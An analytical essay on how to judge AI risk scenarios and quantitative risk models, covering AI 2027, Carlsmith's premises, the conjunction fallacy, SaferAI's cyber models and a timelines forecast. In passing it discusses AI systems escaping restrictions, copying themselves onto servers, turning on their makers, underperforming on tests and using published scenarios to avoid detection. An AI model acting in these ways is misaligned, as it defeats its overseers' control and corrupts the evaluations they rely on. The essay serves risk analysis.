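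The AI Futures Project found a mistake in its own work while writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development. It realised that neither country could confirm that the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist yet. It revised the earlier part of the story to include an urgent programme to develop that technology. The discovery also changed which policies the group considered most urgent in the real world.

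The group says a policy should pass this test, but passing isn't enough. It compares the scenario to the blueprint a construction firm submits with its bid, which helps the client reject unrealistic plans but doesn't oblige the client to hire the firm. It also admits that the test suits comprehensive plans better than small measures. Making AI companies liable for harm, for example, would do little in the world of *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain has to choose between trusting a dangerous system and losing its lead to a Chinese rival. But someone worried mainly about criminal misuse could write a scenario in which liability works well.

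### Choosing the scenarios that a policy survives

If liability can look useful in one scenario and not in another, authors can make their favourite policies look good by choosing which scenarios to include. For example, a company that wanted to sell grid AI could leave the bottom-right scenario out of the table and announce that its safety plan works in every scenario it considered.

The AI Futures Project's next large scenario, *AI 2040* (July 2026), raises this problem openly. It recommends a course of action without predicting that anyone will follow it. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to control the supply of AI chips and inspect each other's data centres, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that America is wise "by narrative fiat" but its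 rivals have to behave believably.

The story therefore can't show that an American government would adopt the plan, but it can help test the narrower claim that China would have reason to accept the deal if America offered it. Alexander argues that China shares many of America's fears about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would benefit it. This may be wrong, but it doesn't simply follow from the stipulation that America is wise.

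The AI Futures Project suggests ways to keep scenario writers honest. It says supporters of a small measure should ask how likely their scenario is, and how far they had to "contort the mainline scenario into a pretzel" to make the measure matter. It also recommends writing many scenarios with different starting conditions. In a reply to a reader, the group adds that a plan is less credible if it works only when some major government or company acts against its own incentives, unless there is a good argument that this will happen.

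The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz offers another defence in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. He argues that unlikely things do happen and that a scenario without any would be even less likely. This is true, but it doesn't justify including only the surprises that help the plan.

A stronger safeguard is to let critics choose some of the futures. In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter gave the plan a harder test than the paper's own story had. The commenter imagined that researchers publish a learning algorithm so efficient that a dangerous AI can run on modest hardware, which would make control of large data centres far less useful. A defender pointed out that the plan also slows research on algorithms. The commenter replied that it lacks the strongest means of doing so, which would be penalties for sharing discoveries.

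Other groups bring in outsiders earlier. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, asked an independent group of experts for feedback while developing its AI scenarios. This gives the experts less influence than letting them choose the scenarios, because an author can ignore feedback. The AI Futures Project also runs exercises in which each participant plays a government, company or other actor and follows its incentives, so no single person decides how every actor behaves.

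### What a model of extinction would have to include

A written scenario can include anything, but readers usually can't calculate what would happen in it. They can with a mathematical model, though only for what the model includes. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a model would have to include to help anyone judge an argument that AI will cause human extinction.

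Kovarik and colleagues use the name *Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* for the hypothesis that almost any goal people could specify for an AI would lead to human extinction if the AI pursued it far enough. The name comes from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. It applies only to an AI with unlimited power to pursue its goal, and they don't claim that such an AI is realistic. Even a proof would therefore leave open whether any AI people could build would cause extinction.

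They explain their method with an example about a rocket. Alice points her rocket straight at the Moon, and Bob argues that it will miss because the Moon will have moved before it arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test Bob's argument, no matter how accurate the model is in other respects.

The argument for extinction has four steps, and each one requires something of the model.

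1. People can't specify their values perfectly, because concepts such as happiness are hard to define precisely. The model therefore can't treat such concepts as basic elements. If the AI simply chooses between an action labelled "help" and one labelled "harm", the model has left out the difficulty of saying what harm is.
2. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has reason to take its surroundings apart for resources. The model must let it change or dismantle almost anything.
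3. Taken to the extreme, this disruption kills everyone, so the model needs an outcome that represents extinction. A racing game in which a boat can crash doesn't have one, even if the crash would kill its captain.
4. A sufficiently powerful AI will get around any restrictions. The model must include at least one means of doing so: other agents that respond flexibly to the AI, the ability to copy itself, restrictions that are part of the environment and therefore open to attack, or possibilities that its designer didn't know about.

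Someone must also have seriously tried to represent the real situation accurately. Chess works as a game, but it is a poor model of a war between medieval kingdoms.

To prove anything rigorously, experts would also have to work out a nearly optimal strategy for each goal the AI might have. They can do this for some variants of poker and for small artificial problems, but those leave out most of what the argument is about. The real world includes everything the four steps require, but nobody can calculate the best strategy in it. Each requirement seems to make a model more complicated, so a model that meets them all may be too complicated to solve. Experimenting instead might require people to build more and more powerful AI. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the process leading to extinction, whether or not the danger is real.

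They offer this as a possibility and don't prove that every adequate model would be too complicated. If they are right, the lack of a mathematical demonstration is poor evidence that AI is safe, because we would expect that lack whether or not AI is dangerous. For the same reason, the difficulty of modelling the danger is no evidence that the danger exists.

They also suggest that researchers could divide the question into parts and study each with a simpler model. Scenario B, with its agent, scorer and flawed barrier, shows how this could work. It can't test the whole argument because it has no outcome that represents extinction. But its barrier is part of the environment, where the agent can attack it, so the scenario can help with one part of the fourth step by showing when an agent would have a motive to get around a restriction.

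## Whether narrative detail adds or removes support

Scenario B contains little more than an agent, a scorer and a barrier, while *AI 2027* has named AI systems, a leaked memo and a committee vote in a particular month. A sceptic can object that each added event is one more thing that has to happen for the story to come true. A supporter can answer that experts can look for a flaw only in a story precise enough to have one. Both are right, so some details must add more support than they remove, while others do not.

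### The conjunction rule

The sceptic's point follows from the *conjunction rule*, which states that two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all:

P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B) ≤ P(B)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI will black out a region next year, and a 30% chance that such a blackout would begin on a winter night. Multiplying these gives a 3% chance of a winter-night blackout caused by an AI. This calculation is valid whether or not the events are independent.

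People often judge a scenario to be more probable when it includes an extra detail that fits the story, even though adding detail can't raise its probability. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a philosophy student. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman think people judged how well each description fitted Linda instead of how likely it was.

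Expertise didn't help much. When practising physicians ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, on average 91% put an unusual symptom combined with a typical one above the unusual symptom alone. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better on the Linda problem, but 36% still made the mistake.

The experiment closest to AI scenarios took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Its 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. An invasion and a suspension together can't be more probable than a suspension alone. Yet the geometric mean of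 the estimates, which limits the influence of a few very high answers, was 0.47% for both events together and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern with other events. A 30% fall in American oil consumption was judged 0.22% likely by itself and 0.36% likely together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Students gave a probability of 2.2% to a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and 3.1% to such a flood after an earthquake in California.

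In each pair, the longer version supplies a cause. Another experiment suggests that this contributes to the error. When students read about a man chosen at random from a health survey, 58% thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, only 29% of a new group made the corresponding error. An author who gives a fictional AI a motive may likewise make its behaviour seem more probable, although the AI could have behaved that way for other reasons. Similarly, Fox and Birke (2002) found in *Forecasting Trial Outcomes* that lawyers assign higher probabilities to possibilities described in more detail.

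### Disputes about the experiments

Some psychologists attribute the effect to the wording. Ralph Hertwig argued that people may take "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone who belongs to either group. He and Kahneman tested this together, with a third psychologist as arbiter, and got mixed results. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with 1,032 people, who estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. The average estimate was about 10 for "bank tellers", 19 for "bank tellers and feminists", and 20 for the less ambiguous "bank tellers and are feminists", so ambiguity doesn't explain the Linda result. But the effect did not appear for a second character, James, a college dropout from a bohemian family. Participants expected about 18 Republicans among 100 people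 like him, and about 15 who were Republicans and artists.

Gerd Gigerenzer, another critic, claims that many such biases disappear when people think in frequencies. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, with some sympathy for both sides. In *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, Marshall and Meins (2026) cite earlier error rates of 87% when people ranked statements, 70% when they rated each from 0 to 100, and 22% when they estimated frequencies, so the errors became less common but did not disappear. According to *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, mild incentives also reduced the errors, and letting people consult one another reduced them greatly, especially in groups of three. A team that reviews a scenario together may therefore do better than a lone reader.

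The objection about wording barely applies to the Istanbul result. Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that each group of forecasters saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean "suspension but no invasion".

A better objection is that the first group may not have thought of an invasion of Poland, while the second group's question may have reminded its members of this real route to a diplomatic break. The mistaken estimate might then be the 0.14%, which would be too low, rather than the 0.47%. The conjunction rule shows that the two averages are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. Tversky and Kahneman themselves suspect that the oil effect was smaller because a large fall in consumption makes people think of a price rise anyway.

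A detail may improve a reader's estimate of an outcome by revealing a way to reach it, but the detailed story can never be more probable than the outcome alone. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible or help to set bounds on its probability, but they warn against using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities.

### One story and the outcome it illustrates

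Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

A reader who considers the steps one at a time will find nothing to object to, yet the story is probably false.

Now suppose there are twenty independent routes to the same outcome, each with a probability of only 2%. The probability that at least one of them occurs is

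1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33.

Each route could be a ten-step story in which each step has, on average, about a 68% probability. A critic can correctly say that one of these stories is 98% likely to be false. But even if the critic proves that this route is impossible, the outcome is still about 32% likely because of the other nineteen.

The author still has to describe the other routes and show that there are about twenty, that 2% is a fair estimate for each, and that they are independent. If every route requires utilities to give an AI control of their switches, the routes will tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance that at least one occurs may be much lower than 33%.

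According to Tversky and Kahneman, scenarios make an outcome that follows from one chain of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways. So a gripping story can lead readers to overestimate the chance of the events it describes and to underestimate a danger that could come about in many ways but doesn't make a memorable story.

The same distinction appears in energy forecasting. *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013), a workshop background note from the Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making, depicts a forecast as a line through a space of possible futures. A single exact line has no finite probability, but a region of that space does. A month-by-month story about AI is close to a line, while the claim "people lose control of AI before 2040" covers a region that many different stories would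 pass through.

### Carlsmith's six premises

An author can also state only the steps that many stories share. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith stated such steps as premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can affordably build highly capable AI systems that make and carry out plans | 65% |
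| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive systems that do | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. Carlsmith called the numbers subjective and unstable, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for dangerous scenarios that don't fit all the premises. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. Small revisions can produce such a change. Raising both 40% figures to 60%, for example, would bring the product to about 12%.

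Carlsmith's premises mention no companies, memos or presidents, so a critic can't dismiss them by pointing to an implausible scene. The date is their most specific detail, and Carlsmith notes that a later one would raise his probability estimates. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) adapts his argument and replaces "by 2070" with "the not-too-distant future". The vaguer date makes the claim more probable but harder to prove wrong.

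### Splitting an argument into stages

Some AI safety writers think that this kind of multiplication produces answers that are too low. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site for mathematics and AI safety, uses a forecast by Nate Silver as an example. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while his chance on prediction markets was 75%.

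On this account, Silver erred by not fully imagining a world in which Trump had already won the early contests. In that world, Trump would be a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in August. Arbital adds that people forget alternative routes that skip a stage, and that they prefer moderate probabilities to extreme ones. Anyone who keeps adding stages at 50% or 70% can therefore make almost any outcome look improbable. Marcus's eight steps at 5% each are an extreme case.

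Correcting the last two stages still leaves the forecast low, though. If the first four stages remain at 50% each and the last two together have a 75% chance, the total rises from 1.6% to about 4.7%. Trump's victory is also a single event, and Arbital concedes that a low estimate beforehand may have been reasonable.

The arithmetic is valid as long as each number takes the earlier stages into account. Listing the stages also lets two people find out where they disagree, so Yudkowsky goes too far when he calls the method "doomed" and recommends against using it at all. A forecaster can guard against the bias by also estimating the final outcome directly and investigating any large gap between the two answers.

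It isn't obvious which to trust when people's direct estimate of the probability of a combination of events differs from the product of their estimates for its parts. Tversky and Kahneman report earlier experiments in which the direct estimate was higher, and they conclude that people overestimate combinations. A critic of multiplication could reply that the estimates for the parts were too low. Tversky and Kahneman have much more experimental evidence for their view than Arbital, which relies mainly on Silver.

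Lists of routes can be abused in the opposite way. If an author keeps thinking of independent routes to disaster and assigns each a 2% chance because a smaller number seems overconfident, fifty routes will give a 64% chance of disaster.

Carlsmith avoided two of the mistakes on Arbital's list by using conditional probabilities and allowing for other routes. Four of his six estimates lie between 40% and 65%, which is what we would expect from a preference for moderate numbers. That is a reason to re-examine the evidence for each premise, but it can't show that the true figures are higher.

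### The details of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has far more than six steps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, and *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay by one of its members, praises the scenario but calls its course "unrealistically smooth". Kokotajlo and his co-authors repeatedly asked what was most likely to happen next, and the answer was never anything very disruptive. Over several years, however, something disruptive probably will happen, such as a war over Taiwan or tariffs on computer chips.

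A simple example shows why this method gives early dates. Suppose a project has ten independent stages, each with an 80% chance of taking one month and a 20% chance of taking six. The most likely length for every stage is one month, so the step-by-step story lasts ten months. That story has a probability of about 11%, at least four times that of any other exact sequence. But the project has an 89% chance of taking longer, and its median length is 20 months.

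The MIRI essay makes the same distinction between the most likely single story, in which people lose control around the end of 2027, and a median of about 2030 or 2031. Adding a war to the story wouldn't solve the problem. The story would be more realistic for including a surprise, but less realistic because that particular surprise probably won't occur.

The scenario's smoothness casts serious doubt on its dates but less on its mechanism, which might work just as well three years later. The essay's more important objection is that OpenBrain's lead over its American rivals is too large, because researchers change jobs and talk at parties, companies publish results, and spies steal secrets. Kokotajlo and Buterin's disagreement about defences was also about whether anyone is close behind the leader. If rivals stay close, events after the committee's vote could go quite differently.

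*Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'*, a post on a discussion site, separates core disagreements from minor ones. One core disagreement is with the scenario's claim that AI makes OpenBrain's research on algorithms 50% faster in early 2026. The post's author, who has worked in software, thinks the usual bottlenecks in organisations are how people work together and deciding what to build, and sees little explanation of why the figure is 50% and not 10%. The minor doubts include details the story could lose without much damage, such as a White House committee that forms within a month and a claim that 10% of Americans regard an AI as a close friend.

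The post also questioned whether Agent-2 could escape and copy itself, suggesting that so few servers could run it that their administrators would notice. A commenter replied that OpenBrain has about 15% of the world's AI computing power and could run roughly a million copies, so one copy needs only about a ten-millionth of the world's AI chips, and many servers are probably that large. A story that said only that the AI escaped would not have given them enough detail to have this argument.

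According to the post, most scenes are sober extrapolations from the scene before, but in three or four places the story inserts science-fiction technology. Marcus complained about much the same jumps. Realistic details on either side of a jump don't justify it, though they may make it harder to notice.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors give two main reasons for writing so concretely. Working through the whole picture made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and specific predictions let people judge years later who was right. The first reason is sound even if the story is improbable, because writers can learn from the work without anyone believing the result. The second is sound only for predictions related to the scenario's mechanism. A survey could confirm that 10% of Americans have a close AI friend, but that result would probably be about as likely whether or not a system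 like Agent-4 would turn against its makers.

### Details that do some work

A detail is worth including when it could be checked and the outcome would no longer follow, at least by that route, if it were false. In the grid story, the neglected battery meets both conditions, but the control-room operator's name and the storm outside don't, although they may make the blackout more frightening.

The battery makes the story less probable, because an AI might disable the switch in some other way, but checking that detail can still be useful. Suppose an engineer gives a 5% probability to the general claim that the AI could disable the switch by some means, and 1% to the claim that it could do so through the battery. She then finds in the maintenance records that the AI sets the replacement dates and that nobody reviews them. If she now gives the battery route 30%, she must give the general claim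 at least 30% too. If she finds instead that technicians replace the battery every year regardless of what the AI schedules, the general claim falls only to about 4%. Checking for the storm wouldn't help, because its presence or absence wouldn't change her view of the switch.

A detail can matter for one claim and not for another. The leaked memo in *AI 2027* has little bearing on whether AI systems could speed up AI research, but it helps explain why a committee gets the chance to restrict Agent-4. Similarly, the year 2027 is unimportant to the question of whether Agent-4's goals could go wrong, but it matters a great deal to a legislator deciding whether a law can wait until 2029.

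## Whether scenarios can ground risk estimates

A legislator deciding whether a law can wait until 2029 needs to know roughly how likely a harm is and how much damage it would do. A scenario contains neither figure, but some risk researchers think both can be estimated from it by splitting it into steps small enough to estimate and tying those estimates to tests of real AI systems. Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe a six-step method for doing this in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, and have tried the method mainly on cyberattacks.

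### From a scenario to a yearly loss

Murray and colleagues begin by choosing scenarios. Combining every attacker, target and kind of attack on their lists would give 560 scenarios. They keep only a few, preferring attacks that have happened before, are realistic, or give AI a lot of opportunity to help.

They then break each scenario into four quantities: how many groups attempt such an attack, how often each group tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. Multiplying the four gives the expected damage per year. The chance of success has to be split further, since an attacker usually has to complete several steps in a row. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with AI tests, which tend to measure narrow skills. But Murray and colleagues warn against splitting too far. An expert judging a broad step can draw on what she knows about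 how it usually turns out. If several experts judge a dozen fragments instead, each may picture a different attack, and their combined estimate may not match any attack that someone could carry out.

The third step is to estimate a baseline, which is what the four quantities would be if attackers made little or no use of AI. The estimates are based on historical rates and incident reports, and an expert in the field reviews the figures. To test whether a reviewer would notice errors, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities, and the reasoning behind those three, before sending them all to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one expert in a field with plenty of records.

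The team first considers AI in the fourth step, when it picks a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for each quantity and ranks the tasks by difficulty. In the fifth, it asks experts how likely a group using an AI is to complete a given part of the attack if a particular task is the hardest that AI can reliably do. The experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and their answers form a curve relating test results to risk. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. The experts discuss their answers and may revise them.

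Finally, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, and combines the values. It repeats this many times to produce a range of possible losses instead of a single figure. Each run uses only one expert, so the estimates of someone who is pessimistic about everything are not mixed with those of more optimistic experts.

Some invented figures for attacks on power companies show what the four quantities do together.

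| | Little or no AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 30 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 8 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $50 million | $60 million |
| Expected damage per year | $100 million | $432 million |

None of the four quantities rises by more than 60%, but the expected damage more than quadruples. Someone who looked only at whether AI makes an attack more likely to succeed would miss most of the increase.

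### What the cyber models found

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. In seven of them, the best AI systems of the time raised the expected damage above the baseline. The estimates rose significantly further for an AI that could do every task on the benchmarks. No single quantity explained the increase in all the scenarios, and AI didn't consistently give more help to either amateurs or skilled attackers.

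Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios, because a single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work. To cover more scenarios, the team had language models play the roles of different security experts, and one human checked their answers for implausible values. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts gave about the same probabilities as the humans, but they often predicted smaller increases in the other quantities, such as the number of attackers.

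The human experts also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The hardest tasks represent AI systems that don't exist yet, so the estimates were least certain for the systems a legislator would most need to know about. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers at this stage. They published the numbers so that experts could pinpoint where they disagree.

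A numerical estimate is also easier to prove wrong than a phrase such as "significantly more damage". If a model predicts ten times the usual losses and recorded losses do not change, the modellers have to explain why. One of the nine scenarios already makes a prediction that can be checked in this way. It implies that once AI can solve every task in a particular benchmark, ransomware groups at a certain skill level will each launch substantially more attacks, enough for security companies to notice.

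### One team to imagine, another to estimate

A method that favors attacks with precedents will tend to miss unprecedented disasters. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) is mostly concerned with such disasters and borrows an idea from terrorism insurance. Each year the US government can ask insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack. One recent request described a car bomb that spreads radioactive material across Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the time and the wind.

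Carpenter and colleagues propose using a series of hypothetical catastrophes to estimate AI risk. One team writes a detailed scenario, and a separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimates how often such an event would occur and what it would cost. An agency adds these figures to the estimates for disasters that have happened, publishes the total for governments and companies to use, and requests another scenario. Ideally, each scenario includes a decision that could have prevented the disaster, so that readers also learn where to intervene.

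The Atlanta request is a precedent only for estimating losses. Insurers were asked what the attack would cost them, not how likely it was, and they could work out the cost from the properties and workers they insure. For AI disasters, underwriters would also have to estimate the likelihood, with no history of claims to guide them.

The underwriters would also have to decide which class of events to estimate. The chance of a bomb going off on that corner at that minute is practically zero, so the estimate has to cover a wider class, such as radioactive bombs in Atlanta or in any large city. Two underwriters who chose different classes could give very different estimates without disagreeing about any facts. Carpenter and colleagues ask which details of a story are enough to base an estimate on, but they leave the question open.

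The formal model divides disasters into three groups, which are those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that "God alone knows". In each round, one kind of disaster moves from the third group to the second. Disasters of each kind occur at random at a steady average rate, and one disaster doesn't make the next more likely. If the rate is λ per year and the average loss is ξ, the expected yearly loss is λξ.

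Carpenter and colleagues compare their process with an analyst who doesn't speculate and picks up only a fraction π of the imagined risk. They prove that the analyst's estimate will differ from that of the process by

(π − 1) × λ × ξ,

where λ and ξ are the underwriters' estimates. Suppose the underwriters expect a certain kind of AI blackout once every 50 years, at a cost of $10 billion. Their expected loss is $200 million a year. An analyst who picks up a quarter of this will say $50 million, which is $150 million too low by the formula.

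But the formula compares the analyst's estimate with the underwriters' estimate, not with the true figure. If such a blackout happens once in 500 years, the true figure is $20 million, so the analyst is wrong by $30 million and the underwriters by $180 million. The proof therefore doesn't show that speculation makes estimates more accurate. For the same reason, Carpenter and colleagues go too far when they say that even biased speculation is better than none as long as it produces new scenarios.

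They also prove that a best stopping point exists and give a rule for finding it, which is to keep paying for rounds as long as the next one's benefit exceeds its cost. Part of that benefit is the gap between the underwriters' estimate and the analyst's, so an agency whose underwriters always guessed too high would rate its own work as very valuable.

Keeping the two teams apart lets outsiders treat a storyteller's catastrophe with scepticism and give it a low probability if it is exaggerated. In the model, this improves the estimates if underwriters correct strongly enough as stories become more exaggerated. Carpenter and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that underwriters can do this and that the teams are independent. They acknowledge that anxious underwriters could make matters worse. The forecasters in Istanbul give some reason for doubt, since they hadn't written the statement about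 an invasion of Poland, and the added detail still seems to have raised their estimates. It might help to ask a second group of underwriters about the general outcome without showing them the story.

Another problem with the proposal, which Carpenter and colleagues raise themselves, is that an AI system that wanted to cause harm could read the published scenarios and act in a way they don't describe. They suggest keeping some of the speculation private, although this would make it harder for outsiders to check.

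### Objections and the modellers' replies

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues 2026), several of the SaferAI modellers and other researchers frankly list the field's problems, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts.

A sceptic might say that the numbers come from the experts and the scenario is only a place to record them. Jackson and colleagues partly agree. They describe expert estimates as a way to fill the gap between what tests of AI measure and what a risk model needs, but warn that relying on them too heavily moves the uncertainty into subjective judgement. Murray and colleagues reply that the nuclear industry also uses expert estimates where data are scarce, and that a structured discussion among several experts limits personal bias.

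This defence is reasonable but limited. As with the engineer who wrote the grid story, the support comes from what the expert knows, and splitting up the question may help her use that knowledge. Using simulated experts is harder to defend, because they learned from human writing and can repeat its biases. Jackson and colleagues also point out that asking AI systems to estimate how dangerous AI systems are is somewhat circular.

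Another objection is that nine scenarios don't cover every cyberattack. Workshop participants suggested that many current models give a lower bound on the risk, which would make them useful for comparing defences but much less useful for declaring a system safe. The total may not even be a lower bound, because it could be too high if the experts overestimated the risk from the listed attacks.

Murray and colleagues concede that their selection favours familiar attacks, but argue that entirely new kinds will probably make up a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. This is plausible for ordinary crime but less convincing for loss of control over AI, to which they also hope to extend the method, because there is no history of such events and no baseline without AI to start from.

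Omissions also occur within a scenario. Models of this type can include a "leak", a small probability that the outcome happens by a route nobody listed. Murray and colleagues set it to zero to keep their first version simple. They say so in a footnote, but someone who saw only the final range of losses would not know.

The structure of a model can also hide uncertainty. Ten quantities form 45 pairs, and any pair might be linked. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models assume no links, although an AI that is good at one part of an attack is probably good at the others. Murray and colleagues account for some links by asking how likely each step is given that the earlier ones succeeded. They still treat the number of attackers as unrelated to the chance of success, but acknowledge that an easier attack would probably attract more attackers.

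This can matter a good deal. Suppose there is an even chance that AI makes an attack easy, in which case there will be 100 attempts a year with a 10% success rate, or leaves it hard, in which case there will be 20 attempts with a 2% success rate. The expected number of successes is

½ × 10 + ½ × 0.4 = 5.2.

A model that multiplies the average number of attempts (60) by the average success rate (6%) gives 3.6 successes, which is about 30% too low. Both averages are correct, so the error comes entirely from multiplying them.

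The estimates are also linked through the tests, because if an AI system performs below its real ability when people test it, every estimate that depends on the tests will be too low. Murray and colleagues leave this possibility out of their present models, but they expect that it would outweigh every other input if they included it.

Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different structures. If the models disagree, people learn which assumptions matter. If they disagree about the total damage but rank the available defences in the same order, a policymaker may not need the total. Weather forecasters also combine models, but they can give more weight to those that have predicted well, and no model of an AI catastrophe has a track record. Models that rely on the same experts may also agree because they share the same mistakes.

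The hardest of these problems is the lack of past events to check a model against. People can check a model of flood damage against past floods, but a model of AI catastrophe is meant to help prevent the events that would test it. One partial substitute is *sensitivity analysis*, changing one input to see how much the output changes. Jackson and colleagues note that if the output hardly responds to a doubtful input, an error in that input may not matter much. But if the input is the main evidence for the forecast, the same result is a problem, because the forecast should depend on that evidence.

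### The timelines model behind *AI 2027*

The research notes published with *AI 2027* include a computer model of when AI will become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. One of its two methods starts from tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate, here 80%. The model starts in 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and calculates when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland, one of its two main forecasters, set that threshold at ten years.

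The forecasters gave a probability of about 40% to steady doubling. They gave another 40% to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. The time for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months, whatever its starting value.

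If a working year has 2,000 hours, getting from 15 minutes to ten years takes about 16 doublings. On the faster curve, that takes 37 months, before any adjustment for AI speeding up its own development. If the starting point were 15 nanoseconds instead, which would describe an AI that can do essentially nothing, reaching ten years would take about 52 doublings. But the later doublings are so quick that the total would be only 45 months. A starting point 60 billion times lower therefore delays the superhuman coder by eight months, compared with more than 13 years under steady doubling.

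Someone tried this in the full simulation, which mixes both curves. The most likely date was still the middle of 2026, although the median was 2035.

The faster curve depends on one measurement, the current doubling time. The forecasters' range for it ran from 2.5 to 9 months, which moves the date of the infinite horizon from 25 months to 90. The 10% matters just as much. At 5% the infinite horizon would arrive in 90 months, and at 15% in 30. The 10% figure is a stipulation, because the original model gave it no range and the notes offered little reason for choosing it over nearby values.

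The forecasters gave reasons for expecting some acceleration. METR's data showed a doubling time of about 3.5 months for 2024–2025, compared with 7 months for the whole period since 2019. They also thought that going from one-month to two-month tasks might require less new skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. And if an AI can eventually do tasks of any length, its horizon has to become infinite. These reasons are consistent with many curves that bend upwards, so they don't single out the one in the model.

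Another of the forecasters' reasons for inferring acceleration counts against it. They noted that companies now release models sooner after training them. Suppose an older model was ready seven months before its release and a newer one only one month before. The time between the two models being ready is then six months longer than the time between their releases, so progress was slower than the release dates suggest.

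Lifland checked the criticisms for factual errors and accepted some of them, but still disagreed about method. He agreed to drop the argument about release dates and to correct the description of the model. A revised version in June 2025 gave the 10% figure a range. This is an improvement because it shows the uncertainty, but the range is still the forecasters' judgement. The forecasters can also point out that they preferred their other method, which doesn't simply extend the time horizon, and that none of them considered 2027 the median date.

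### Does the answer move when the evidence moves?

The nanosecond experiment works on any quantitative model. A reader changes a measured input, first within the range the measurements allow and then far outside it. If the answer doesn't change, the measurement doesn't support it.

The next things to vary are the modelers' own choices, such as the shape of a curve or the assumption that two quantities are unrelated. If these choices affect the result more than the data do, most of the argument should be about them. For the timelines model, the argument should then focus on why progress would accelerate by 10% per doubling, rather than on whether today's horizon is 15 or 20 minutes.

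The cyber models do better on this test because a higher benchmark score leads to a higher estimate of damage. But the size of the increase depends on the curve the experts drew, so a reader who doubts the curve has little reason to trust the new estimate just because it uses a real test result. Dark Speculation, as Carpenter and colleagues describe it, has no fixed step for using AI test results. Its figures for imagined disasters change when the underwriters change their minds. An agency could improve the process a great deal by giving the underwriters test results and asking them to explain how each one affects their estimates.

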